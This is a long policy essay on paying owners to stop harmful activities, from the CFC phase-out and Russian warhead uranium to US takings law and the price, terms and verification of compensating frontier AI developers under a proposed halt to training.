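The buyout of CFC factories dealt with both free riders and replacement. Manufacturers used CFCs, which destroy the ozone layer, in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed governments to phase them out. China did not join until 1991 and India until 1992, after the industrialised countries had agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra cost of meeting their obligations.

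Industrialised countries contribute to the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund in proportion to their share of the United Nations budget, so none has to guess what the others will give. A committee with equal numbers of donor and recipient countries sets the payments. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million and India $82 million to phase out their CFC production year by year. Auditors checked each year's output before the next instalment was paid. The treaty required developing countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 2005 and end it by 2010. China stopped nearly all its production in July 2007, two and a half years early.

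Members also had to stop trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty. A government that stayed out to attract the displaced factories would have lost its main customers. Harstad's group of countries would have had to buy out every marginal producer, but the Montreal governments could make production abroad unprofitable and then bring the producing countries into the treaty. Every country had joined by 2009.

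We can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the ban, because the payments helped persuade governments to accept the ban. Cheap substitutes also mattered. Refrigerator makers could switch to HCFCs, but these also damage the ozone layer, and the fund later had to pay China again, this time to stop making HCFCs.

Compliance did not last everywhere. Air measurements showed that world emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, rose after 2012, although governments had reported no production since 2010. Scientists using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan traced about half of the increase to eastern China, where some foam makers were using newly made CFC-11. The old owners had been paid to close their factories, but newcomers had secretly entered the trade. Emissions fell again after 2018, when Chinese inspectors began to look for illegal factories.

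### Uranium from Russian warheads

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia had far more nuclear warheads than it could maintain, and many people feared that thieves would steal the uranium inside them. In February 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of it over twenty years, roughly the amount in 20,000 warheads. Russian plants diluted the uranium until it was useless for weapons but suitable for power stations. The American company USEC bought the fuel and sold it to electricity companies, and the last shipment arrived in December 2013.

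This was an ordinary voluntary sale. The buyers needed the fuel, which produced about a tenth of American electricity for much of the period. The two sides first negotiated the price directly and from 2003 used a formula that followed the market. American taxpayers therefore paid very little for a large reduction in danger, whereas the German and Dutch governments had nothing to resell.

The arrangement nearly failed after the US government sold USEC to private investors in 1998, which gave the company a commercial reason to limit what it paid a foreign competitor. Russia held back deliveries in a dispute over the fuel's natural uranium component. Congress ended the dispute by providing $325 million to buy the natural uranium from 1997 and 1998. Like Webb in Arizona, USEC was paying for other people's safety while looking after its own profits.

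Russia would probably have dismantled many of the warheads without the deal, since it could not afford to keep them. But it would have had to store the uranium and could have put it back into weapons later. The purchase removed 500 tonnes for good, since turning the diluted fuel back into weapons material would mean enriching it again. Russia kept hundreds of tonnes more, so it could still make warheads.

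### What the successful buyouts have in common

The CFC closures and the warhead purchase came closest to ending a danger permanently at a reasonable price. In both, something besides the payment kept the activity from restarting. The treaty banned CFC production and cut off trade with countries that had not joined, and dilution made the uranium unfit for weapons. Germany's closure dates and the cancelled Dutch production rights serve the same purpose. The HFC-23 credits had no such safeguard, and factories collected them year after year. Ecuador kept its oil and remained free to drill.

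The successful payers also had a way to raise the money. Germany and the Netherlands used taxes, the Multilateral Fund divided its costs by an agreed scale, and USEC sold the fuel. Only Ecuador depended on donations. Britain also combined public money with a ban when it abolished slavery in 1833. That buyout worked, but the money went to the wrong people, the slave owners.

In most of the seven cases, there were strong reasons for the activity to shrink anyway, so they cannot show how much the money achieved. German reactors had been due to close since 2002, many coal plants were old, and many Dutch farmers were near retirement. Governments also tend to choose such industries because they are cheap to buy out, so these cases provide little evidence about stopping an activity whose owners expect to become much richer from it.

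The closest evidence comes from owners whose business improved after they signed. Electricity prices rose almost eightfold between 2020 and 2022, but RWE closed its plants on the agreed dates, except for two that it kept open longer under a new agreement with the government. Most of the Dutch farmers who changed their minds did so before signing. Of the 1,019 who had signed by October 2025, only 61 had withdrawn, although hundreds more had not yet asked for the second payment and could still withdraw by returning the first.

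## Would a government have to pay AI developers if it stopped their work?

When Germany closed its nuclear reactors, its constitutional court required compensation only where the state had created expectations and then failed to meet them. American courts would start from the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation".

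The clause usually decides only who bears the cost of a halt. If a court finds a taking, the government can normally keep its restriction but owes the owner the market value of what it took. The result resembles rule four, with taxpayers paying on behalf of those endangered. If the court finds no taking, the actor stops at its own expense, as under rule one. An owner can claim compensation even if the law that stopped him offers none, because he can sue under the Constitution. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that a government that withdraws its restriction after losing such a case must still pay for the time it was in force.

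### A brewery, a brickyard and some cedar trees

Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, in 1877. Three years later the state's voters banned the making and selling of alcoholic drinks. The building and its machinery were worth $10,000 as a brewery and $2,500 for any other use. In Mugler v. Kansas (1887), the Supreme Court held that the state owed him nothing, because it had only stopped him from using the brewery in a way the legislature considered harmful to the public and had not taken it for its own use. The Court added that Kansas had let him build the brewery but had never promised to keep the law unchanged.

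J. C. Hadacheck made bricks on land he had bought for its clay when it lay outside Los Angeles. The city grew around him, annexed the land and banned brickmaking there. He valued the land at $800,000 for brickmaking and $60,000 for any other use. In Hadacheck v. Sebastian (1915), the Court again required no payment, although he was there before the city and, by his figures, would lose more than nine-tenths of the land's value. His position was much like Spur's, so the Arizona court gave the feedlot more than the Constitution required.

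In Miller v. Schoene (1928), the Supreme Court upheld a Virginia order requiring a landowner named Miller to cut down his ornamental red cedars, which hosted a fungus that was ruining apple orchards. The state allowed him $100 for the work and let him keep the timber, but paid nothing for the loss of the living trees. The Court did not decide whether the cedars were a nuisance. It reasoned that Virginia had to either destroy the cedars or let them ruin the orchards, and could save the apples because they were more valuable. Coase later described nuisance disputes in much the same way, as choices about which party to harm.

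National prohibition produced two more decisions. Congress banned the sale of liquor for drinking near the end of the First World War, and a Kentucky warehouse company argued that this took its whisky. The Court disagreed in 1919, noting that owners had been free to sell their stock for more than seven months after the law passed. In 1920 it ruled against the brewer Jacob Ruppert, whose weak beer Congress had banned with no such delay. The Court assumed his beer was not intoxicating, but held that Congress could ban it to make the wider ban enforceable. A government could use that argument to defend a limit on AI training that also stops some harmless models.

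A wartime shutdown is an even closer parallel to a federal pause on AI. In 1942 the government closed most American gold mines to free miners and equipment for more urgent work. The owners had done nothing dangerous, yet in 1958 the Supreme Court refused them compensation because the government had never occupied or used the mines.

### When a regulation goes too far

These cases alone would let a government close almost any business without paying, but in 1922 the Court ruled for a Pennsylvania coal company that a new law had barred from mining under houses. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a regulation that "goes too far" is a taking, though he did not say how far that was.

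The modern test comes from Penn Central v. New York City (1978). The owners of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys on top of it, and the city refused because the station was a protected landmark. The Court weighed the economic loss, the owners' reasonable expectations when they invested, and the character of the government's action, since physically occupying property is harder to justify than regulating its use. The city won. The judges considered the whole site, which still earned money as a station, and not just the space above the roof, which the owners argued they had lost entirely.

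Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council (1992) created a stricter rule. David Lucas paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots, and two years later the state banned building on them. The Court held that a regulation that leaves land with no economic use requires compensation, however good the reason for it, unless property or nuisance law already ruled out what the owner wanted to do. Justice Antonin Scalia gave the example of a nuclear plant found to stand on an earthquake fault. The government could order its removal without paying, because the owner never had a right to run it there. South Carolina's courts found no such law against building houses there, and the state eventually bought the lots.

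Scalia doubted that this rule protected movable property as much as land. Anyone who makes goods for sale, he wrote, should expect that new regulation might make those goods worthless. Model weights, the numbers that training produces and a model needs to run, are closer to goods than to land.

In Tahoe-Sierra (2002), planners had banned building around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while they worked out how to protect the water. Landowners argued that Lucas applied because they had lost all use of their land for that time. The Court rejected this argument by six votes to three, because land regains its value when a temporary ban ends. It said courts should instead apply the Penn Central test, though it suggested they should be especially suspicious of any moratorium longer than a year.

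### What the superintelligence bill offers developers

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that it would permanently ban systems that exceed human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity, but considered it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, reports that the pause would start immediately and last until a new federal department has its staff and rules. Companies building advanced AI would then need a charter from the department.

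Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their own summary of the bill, list the ban, the pause, supervised destruction and penalties. They list no compensation for developers, shareholders or workers. Developers who wanted money would have to sue for it, and no court has yet ruled on a halt to AI work. The older cases suggest these answers:

| Measure | Closest case | Would the government probably have to pay? |
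|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on training | Tahoe-Sierra | No, unless it lasts for years |
| Permanent ban on training more capable models | Mugler, Hadacheck | No, especially if developers can keep selling the models they have |
| Destruction of chips and weights | Miller | Probably not for dangerous weights, more likely for chips |
| Seizure of chips or weights for the government's own use | Horne (below) | Yes |
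| Transfer of shares to the government | Horne (below) | Yes, unless courts accept that it is a tax |

#### A pause

The government would almost certainly owe no compensation for a pause of a few months. But the bill's pause has no end date, and Congress could take years to fund a department and confirm its head. Developers could also argue that chips are not like land. A plot beside Lake Tahoe is as useful after 32 months as before. But suppose a company owns chips that cost $30 billion and lose a fifth of that value each year as faster ones appear. If they stood idle for 32 months, the company would permanently lose $16 billion of their value. The government would reply that the company could still use the chips to run its existing models or rent them out.

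The same reasoning applies to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a separate bill that Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026 to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes safeguards. The bill would restrict land use, as the Tahoe rules did, and the owner of a plot meant for a data centre could build something else there.

#### A permanent ban

A permanent ban on more capable models would cost developers far more, because much of what investors pay for is the profit from models that do not exist yet. Penn Central makes that loss hard to recover. A court would probably treat the right to train better models as one part of the company's property, like the space above Grand Central, and ask what the company could still earn from the rest. If it could still sell its current models, it would be in roughly the position of Penn Central, which could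 earn money from the station without building the tower. The answer might change if foreign rivals kept improving and took the company's customers within a few years, though a court might blame the rivals for that loss.

The developers' expectations would not help them much. Cappelletti reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for more government oversight, which makes it awkward to argue that they invested without expecting any. They could cite President Trump's encouragement, but he did not promise them anything, just as Kansas had not promised Mugler anything. Trump told the United Nations that whoever wins superintelligence "wins" and that America would stay ahead, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A company might have a separate contract claim if the ban prevented it from performing a federal contract.

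The bill may also cover existing models. A critic in Reason points out that it would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate AI research. Sanders and Casar have said that today's models can already do that. On this reading, the law would take existing products off the market. A developer with nothing else to sell would lose its current business as well as its planned one, whereas Penn Central kept its station and lost only the proposed tower. Such a developer would have the strongest case for compensation under a ban, although Hadacheck and Mugler lost most of the value of their property and received nothing.

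Scholars disagree about whether the law should be this hard on owners. Richard Epstein, a law professor who favours strong property rights, argued in *Takings* (1985) that almost every restriction on property is a partial taking, and that the government must pay for it unless it gives the owners something comparable in return or prevents a wrong such as a nuisance. Under his test, the government could ban training without paying only if training wrongs other people. That is hard to establish before any harm has occurred, and courts seldom treat an activity as a nuisance in advance unless the harm is nearly certain. Joseph Sax, an environmental lawyer, proposed in 1964 that the government should pay when it acquires resources for its own enterprises, but not when it settles a conflict between private parties. Under Sax's test, the government would not have to pay for a ban that protects the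 public from developers. The Supreme Court has not adopted either theory in full, but its decisions on closing businesses fit Sax's better.

#### Chips and weights

Sax's distinction also predicts how courts treat physical property. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), raisin growers had to hand over part of their crop, 47 per cent in one year, to a reserve that a government-backed committee controlled. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, although a limit on how many raisins the growers could sell would not automatically have required compensation. If the government took a developer's chips for a national laboratory, it would owe the developer the chips' market value.

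An order to destroy property because it is dangerous is different. The 1887 decision about Kansas also upheld the destruction of liquor and bar equipment at places that broke the law. In 2020 a federal appeal court held that Maryland could ban devices that make guns fire faster without compensating people who had bought them legally. Weights that could help someone build a biological weapon would fit these cases. Chips fit less well, because a processor that can be used to train a forbidden model can also be used to forecast the weather. Destroying the chips would end their harmless uses too, and the government could instead lock them up or let the company sell them to a permitted user.

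Secret weights probably count as property too. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Court held that the Takings Clause protects trade secrets. The case concerned test data that a pesticide maker had given to regulators. The company could seek compensation for data it had submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it had submitted knowing that officials might use or publish it. A developer that gave the government its weights for a safety test under a promise of secrecy would have a similar claim if the government passed them to a competitor.

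None of this protects a company that breaks a valid ban, because the government does not owe compensation for punishing a crime. The bill's penalties include up to 20 years in prison and what its sponsors call a corporate death penalty. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, explains this as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter.

### The plan to take half the stock

Sanders's second bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June 2026, would give the public half of the largest AI companies through what his Senate office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* calls a one-time 50 per cent tax on their stock. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) puts the threshold for the tax at $200 million in yearly gross receipts. An independent commission would hold the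 shares, pay dividends to the public and use its votes to block decisions that harm Americans. The bill would not ban anything, but Sanders said the public must be able to slow AI down, so the plan could also lead to a halt through a shareholders' vote.

The law professor Ilya Somin argued that the plan would violate the Takings Clause. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, Somin (2026) reasoned that stock is private property and that seizing half of it is confiscation even if the owners keep the rest, just as it would be if the government seized half of someone's house. He cited a joint essay in which Epstein and Eduardo Peñalver, two takings scholars who agree on little else, accept that the guarantee of compensation must at least cover outright confiscation.

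Sanders justified the plan by arguing that companies had built AI from humanity's books, songs, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment. That may be a good reason to tax them, but it is a weak answer to Somin. If a developer unlawfully copied a novel, the novelist has the claim, and the Treasury cannot collect it for her by taking shares in the company.

The better defence is that the plan is a tax. The Supreme Court has held that the Takings Clause does not ordinarily limit taxation, and in 2013 it called this beyond dispute. Somin wrote before Sanders published the bill, but Sanders had already called the plan a tax in a Senate speech on 1 June, as Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* records. The bill makes the plan an excise, a tax on an activity, and companies could not pay it with existing shares, according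 to American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition*. A company with 100 shares would presumably have to issue another 100 to the government for the public to own half. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but each share would represent half as large a stake in the company.

Courts could still decide that the tax is really a taking. An ordinary tax takes money, and the company chooses what to sell to raise it. This one would take voting shares from a small group of companies, with no option to pay in cash. Horne is the obvious precedent, because the government lost that case by demanding raisins when it could have reached much the same end by regulation. But the raisins already existed and belonged to the growers, while the new shares would not exist until the law required them. Somin's argument seems stronger if courts focus on what shareholders lose than if they focus on the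 form of the tax. If he is right, the government would owe the shareholders roughly the $7 trillion that Sanders expects the fund to be worth, which would defeat the purpose of the plan.

A voluntary purchase would avoid the problem. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites reports that Trump administration officials have held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits. The institute, a free-market think tank, opposes all such stakes.

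Sanders's two bills also work against each other. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) notes that the more Congress restricts AI, the less money there will be for the public fund. If the public already owned half the shares when Congress imposed a ban, the public would bear half of the shareholders' loss, and half the benefit of any compensation the courts awarded would go back to the fund.

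### Claims from abroad

The European Court of Human Rights similarly distinguishes taking property from restricting its use. It normally expects compensation when a state takes ownership, but it lets states control how people use property if the burden on the owner is not excessive. Many treaties also let foreign investors bring a claim against a government before international arbitrators instead of its own courts, as Vattenfall did against Germany. These treaties usually require governments to treat investors fairly and to pay for expropriation. A Singaporean fund with shares in an American developer could bring such a claim under the two countries' 2004 trade agreement, but a Japanese investor could not, because Japan and the United States have no such treaty. The fund would probably lose if it challenged a general ban. When California banned a petrol additive that was polluting its groundwater,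 the Canadian company Methanex, which made an ingredient of the additive, sought nearly $1 billion from the United States. The arbitrators rejected the claim in 2005, holding that a government need not compensate foreign investors for a fair, non-discriminatory regulation with a public purpose unless it had specifically promised them not to regulate. A developer's foreign shareholders would have a better case if the government had made such a promise to attract their money, or if the ban covered foreign-owned companies but not American ones.

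## Could frontier AI developers be paid to stop, and on what terms?

American courts would probably let Congress halt development of the most capable AI models without compensating the developers, but Congress could still choose to pay them. Germany paid RWE to close lignite plants, although the German parliament's researchers thought the state could in principle close them without compensation. Payment might likewise win votes for a halt to AI development, or persuade a company to stop before a law required it.

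Published plans for a halt rely mainly on prohibition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to postpone AI smarter than humans until it can be built safely. The United States and China would lead a ban on training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations, slightly less than a near-leading model needed in 2025. Inspectors would monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

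The draft treaty's payments to owners are for chips. A government could buy the chips, or offer owners cheap electricity for keeping them in a monitored data centre. It could also buy broken chips at a lower price and destroy them so that nobody repairs them in secret. Scher and colleagues expect such offers to help most with clusters of roughly 16 to 100 chips, which satellites cannot detect. The big developers could keep their data centres and continue selling access to existing models, but the draft includes no compensation for the profits they might have earned from better ones.

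Scher and colleagues also mention two precedents for paying researchers. After the Second World War, Project Overcast gave German rocket engineers well-paid American jobs. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center kept former Soviet nuclear scientists employed in peaceful work.

Other proposals would give developers even less. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) would have the government take over the two companies if they cannot survive as private firms, with no golden parachute for executives or investors. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) would have an intermediary help developers share computing power and data, and charge them a fee to cover the extra risk of catastrophe their faster progress creates. Nobody seems to have published a detailed scheme for buying developers out, so the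 price and terms have to be inferred from older buyouts, with invented figures where no real ones exist.

### What a buyer would get, and at what price

A government could buy a whole company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026 (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The Associated Press valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day's trading. By 4 December the shares stood about 45 per cent above the offer price, according to Fortune, which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion. Besides ending frontier training, the government would own a business that took in $17 billion in the third quarter, and it could resell it on condition that no later owner trained a more capable model.

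A government could pay a company only for what it would lose by giving up frontier training, which is the difference between its value with that training and its value without it. Suppose Anthropic is worth $2.2 trillion now and would be worth $700 billion if it could sell only its existing models. Its promise to stop would then cost $1.5 trillion. The true figure would be hard to determine from the share price, because investors pay a single price for both the present business and the one they hope it will become.

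The loss also depends on who else stops. If Anthropic alone stopped training new models, it would soon lose its customers to rivals' newer ones. If every developer stopped, Anthropic's existing models would remain among the best, and it would save the cost of training replacements. Buying out the whole industry might therefore cost much less than the sum of what each company would ask to stop alone.

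A government could also pay developers to delay. If the profits from future models are worth $1.5 trillion today and investors discount future money at 10 per cent a year, a one-year delay in all those profits costs investors about $136 billion. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A 14-year delay would cost investors about $1.1 trillion, nearly three-quarters of the price of a permanent halt.

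The only market evidence on the cost of a delay comes from a very short one. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose when it announced on 30 November 2026 that it would start training its next model at least six weeks late. The rise may have had other causes, but it gives a valuer no reason to award compensation for a six-week delay.

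Critics of the lignite deal wanted Germany to base compensation on unrecovered investment instead of lost profits. For Anthropic, the closest figure to unrecovered investment is the roughly $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing, that Fortune found in the company's November 2026 securities filing. Much of this money is still unspent, and the computers could run existing models. If Anthropic could use or resell four-fifths of what it has ordered, it would lose about $179 billion.

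The cheapest option is to pay the researchers to work on something else. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers in total. Paying each of them $1 million a year would cost $5 billion a year, or $50 billion over ten years. Some earn far more than that, but Scher and colleagues write that only a few hundred are commonly believed to be critical. Paying 500 of them $10 million each would also cost $5 billion.

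A payment breaks even when the fall in the probability of catastrophe that it brings about, multiplied by the value of the lives at stake, equals its price. As before, the table values 8 billion lives at $1 million each. The last row uses $14 trillion, twice what Sanders expects half the stock of the largest AI companies to be worth. That figure probably includes businesses that have little to do with frontier training.

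| What the payment covers | Price | Smallest fall in the probability of extinction that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years' pay for 5,000 researchers | $50 billion | 1 in 160,000 |
| A one-year delay at Anthropic | $136 billion | 1 in 59,000 |
| Computing that Anthropic has ordered and could not use | $179 billion | 1 in 45,000 |
| A permanent end to Anthropic's frontier training | $1.5 trillion | 1 in 5,300 |
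| All of Anthropic's shares | $2.2 trillion | 1 in 3,600 |
| All shares in the largest AI companies | $14 trillion | 1 in 570 |

Some people inside the industry think the danger is far greater than any of these fractions. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its safety methods, put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. If he is right, removing a fiftieth of the danger would justify even the $14 trillion. Someone who puts the whole danger at 1 in 10,000 would not pay for anything below the third row, even if the purchase removed all of the danger.

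The price leaves out what everybody else would lose. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic and has an interest in saying so, believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. A halt that delayed such cures could cost more than any company's shares are worth. If it postponed by a year treatments that would save 10 million people annually, the loss would be $10 trillion at the same $1 million a life, and the halt would have to cut the probability of extinction by a further 1 in 800 to make up for it. Scher and colleagues would reduce this loss by letting people keep using existing models and by exempting narrow work such as drug discovery.

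### Would rivals carry on?

Developers say that stopping one of them would not slow the others. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that in September the heads of the largest laboratories said publicly that progress was too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. They add that a company that paused while the rest continued could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer.

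Companies that do not want to stop would say this whether or not it was true. But the economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reached a similar conclusion with a model of three competing laboratories. Each gains by arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the model, racing laboratories get through the "takeoff", the period when AI rapidly improves, in 18 months. A common limit on the share of resources they put into research lengthens this to 69 months. If only one laboratory holds back, the race does not slow, because the others gain as much from speeding up as they did before.

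On these figures, paying one developer to stop would gain no time, while an arrangement that binds all three would gain more than four years. The payment might not have to be large. If the developers race only because they cannot trust one another, each may benefit from a common limit and need no money to accept it. A permanent halt is different because it would take away the prize they are racing for.

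*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is more hopeful about what companies might do unaided. It models two profit-seeking firms that would both lose all future profits in a disaster. The leading firm may race some distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pause until either safety research or its rival catches up. Under other conditions, both race for ever. This suggests paying in yearly instalments rather than a lump sum, because a firm that expects further payments has more to lose from a disaster.

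Foreign rivals are harder to include. Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but in *How to pace the US frontier* it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods. If the United States and China both stopped, Scher and colleagues expected somebody else to catch up within a couple of years unless the two enforced the halt worldwide.

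Paying AI developers to stop for a year is worthwhile only if people use the year for safety research. A feedlot does harm every day it operates, so each day without it is a gain. By contrast, AI developers mainly fear building a system nobody can control, and that system would be just as dangerous a year later without the research. The payers would then have gained only the year itself. If a year of safety research cut the probability of extinction from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent, it would be worth $8 trillion.

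The terms of a delay could include safety work. One of the AI Futures Project's options would require companies to use at least 70 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 25 per cent for safety research, and to publish the safety results. Officials would then not need to decide which research is really about safety, because a company gains little from making its models more capable if its competitors can read how it did so. Since the companies would keep earning money, any compensation would be lower.

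Buying chips may work better than buying companies, because researchers whose company closes can start another, but they would still need thousands of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of these, that a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and that one firm supplies the machines for printing them. But unlike Harstad's coal seams, chips wear out and factories make more, so a buyer who did not also limit production would have to keep buying. Even a fixed stock of chips becomes more dangerous over time, because each year researchers need only about a third as much computing to train an equally capable model.

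### Would the money draw others into the race?

A promise to buy out frontier developers would reward anybody who became one. If compensation were full, an investor in a new laboratory could ignore the chance of a ban. A cut-off date in the past would exclude newcomers from the scheme, but companies that already qualified could still raise their payments by building more data centres or more capable models, unless the government also fixed the amounts as of that date.

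Market value is a poor basis for setting the payments. Once investors expect a government to pay $2.2 trillion for a company, its shares are worth at least that much, however dangerous or unprofitable its work turns out to be. A valuer would therefore have to use a price from before anyone expected a buyout. Paying market value would also reward the developer closest to a breakthrough, which is likely to be creating the most danger.

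Gan's model suggests another reason to avoid such payments. Laboratories in the model race because they gain from being ahead. A buyout that gave the leader ten times as much as the company in third place would increase that gain until the sale. Equal payments would not increase it, but the leader would lose more than it received and would resist.

Congress could hold the price down as Germany did with hard coal, by taking bids from companies for two years and then banning frontier training without compensating those that remained. But with only a handful of bidders, the auction might lack competition, the problem that ruled out an auction for lignite. The offer would also attract the weakest companies first. Paying them might be useful, as with Harstad's unopened mine, because they would otherwise expand when the leaders stopped, but it wouldn't make anyone safer until then.

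### How would anyone know the work had stopped?

Unlike a one-time purchase of a company's shares, a paid halt would require the government to check every day that nobody was training a forbidden model. The AI Futures Project thinks outside auditors with the access of an ordinary employee could do this for American companies. The simplest rule would require a company to use all its computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. A company could try to evade this rule by having an outside firm generate training data, or by saving its customers' conversations to train on later, so the rule would have to ban both. Staff could also keep finding ways to run models with less computing power, which would leave the company with more spare capacity when the halt ended.

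Countries that distrust each other would first need inspectors to find the chips. Scher and colleagues say that facilities with more than 10,000 H100s are visible in satellite images because of their size, heat and power lines. A group with only 16 would need about two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10^24 operations. Payment helps most with the difficult cases in between, because an owner with 100 chips in a warehouse may prefer a cheque to the risk of prosecution. But paying known owners may not prevent new secret operations. In China, illegal CFC-11 makers set up in secret after the government had paid the old factories to close.

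Inspectors can currently distinguish training from serving customers because training needs much faster connections between chips. That distinction is enough as long as existing models are not themselves dangerous. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, if developers created a model that could cause a catastrophe, inspectors would have to check what people did with it, even on small clusters. A buyout agreed after that point would cost more to police and might not remove the danger, since a government can buy a company's chips without knowing who has a copy of its model.

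Research is the hardest activity to check, because a researcher whom the government pays to work on something else can still think about training methods. Scher and colleagues propose that officials interview former researchers and track where they work. Paying researchers in instalments that stop if they return to the field would give them a reason to cooperate, and their colleagues less reason to follow anyone who left.

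### Who would pay?

Buying Anthropic's shares would cost about $6,500 per person if the United States paid alone, or $275 per person if the whole world paid. People everywhere would be safer even if only Americans paid, so other governments would have a reason to free ride. The same incentive left Ecuador with $13 million of the $3.6 billion it had asked for. Under the draft treaty, members of the governing council, initially the United States and China, would pay the coalition's running costs, but there is no fund for compensating developers. The Multilateral Fund, which paid for the CFC closures, is the obvious model for one.

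Payment is also an awkward way to bring China into an agreement. American voters would hardly support paying Chinese companies to stop, and the Chinese government can order them to stop without American money. Scher and colleagues instead propose that member countries could keep buying AI chips for permitted uses, but would generally not sell chips or chip-making equipment to countries that stay outside, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with non-members.

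A government could also compensate developers without spending much. If it stopped all of them at once and let them keep their customers, it would protect them from better competitors, and they could charge higher prices. Their customers would then cover part of their loss. Calabresi and Melamed describe a similar arrangement, in which a builder gives up land for a school in return for being allowed to build more densely on the rest.

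### Do developers have a claim?

Developers broke no law by training frontier models, and politicians encouraged them. In November, investors bought Anthropic's shares on a public exchange. A halt would impose a large loss on a few companies for everybody's benefit. France's highest administrative court thought the public should share this kind of burden when it compensated the maker of an imitation cream.

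But the cream was harmless, and the developers have said their own product could cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues note that in 2015 Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and that in 2023 Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent. Anyone who bought Anthropic's shares in November 2026 could have read Amodei's September essay, which said that developers must slow down. Many of the company's commitments are also recent and, like Spur's later pens, came after the warning. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that it signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

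Developers could object that denying a company compensation because its chief executive admitted the danger punishes candour and will lead other chief executives to say nothing. This objection would hold if only the companies that spoke up lost their claims. But the warnings were public, and investors in silent companies had read them too, so a court could treat all investors as having had notice.

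The companies would also be owed little under Nozick's principle of compensation. A developer that can still sell its existing models is in the same position as most firms, which make money without endangering everyone. Technicians and office staff who lost their jobs would have a stronger claim to help while they looked for work. Researchers earning $1 million a year could manage without help, though a government might pay them anyway to keep them from working abroad.

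Many people who fear extinction would simply forbid the work. They think nobody is entitled to risk 8 billion lives, so developers have nothing to sell. The draft treaty and the Sanders-Casar bill take this approach. The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could already make its companies slow down with little setup time. Writing for the same group, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would pause AI research as soon as possible. Under this plan, the United States would then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. It would resume only if China insisted on racing, and then as slowly as it safely could.

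A ban costs the payers nothing, and a few companies with enormous data centres could not easily evade it at home. Payment would be justified only if it achieved something a ban could not, such as bringing hidden chips into the open or keeping researchers from moving to a country without a ban. It might also weaken opposition in Congress, where a company worth $2.2 trillion has many shareholders to support it. In that case the money would be more like the £20 million paid to slave owners than the repayment of a debt, and the government should pay no more than it takes to pass the law.

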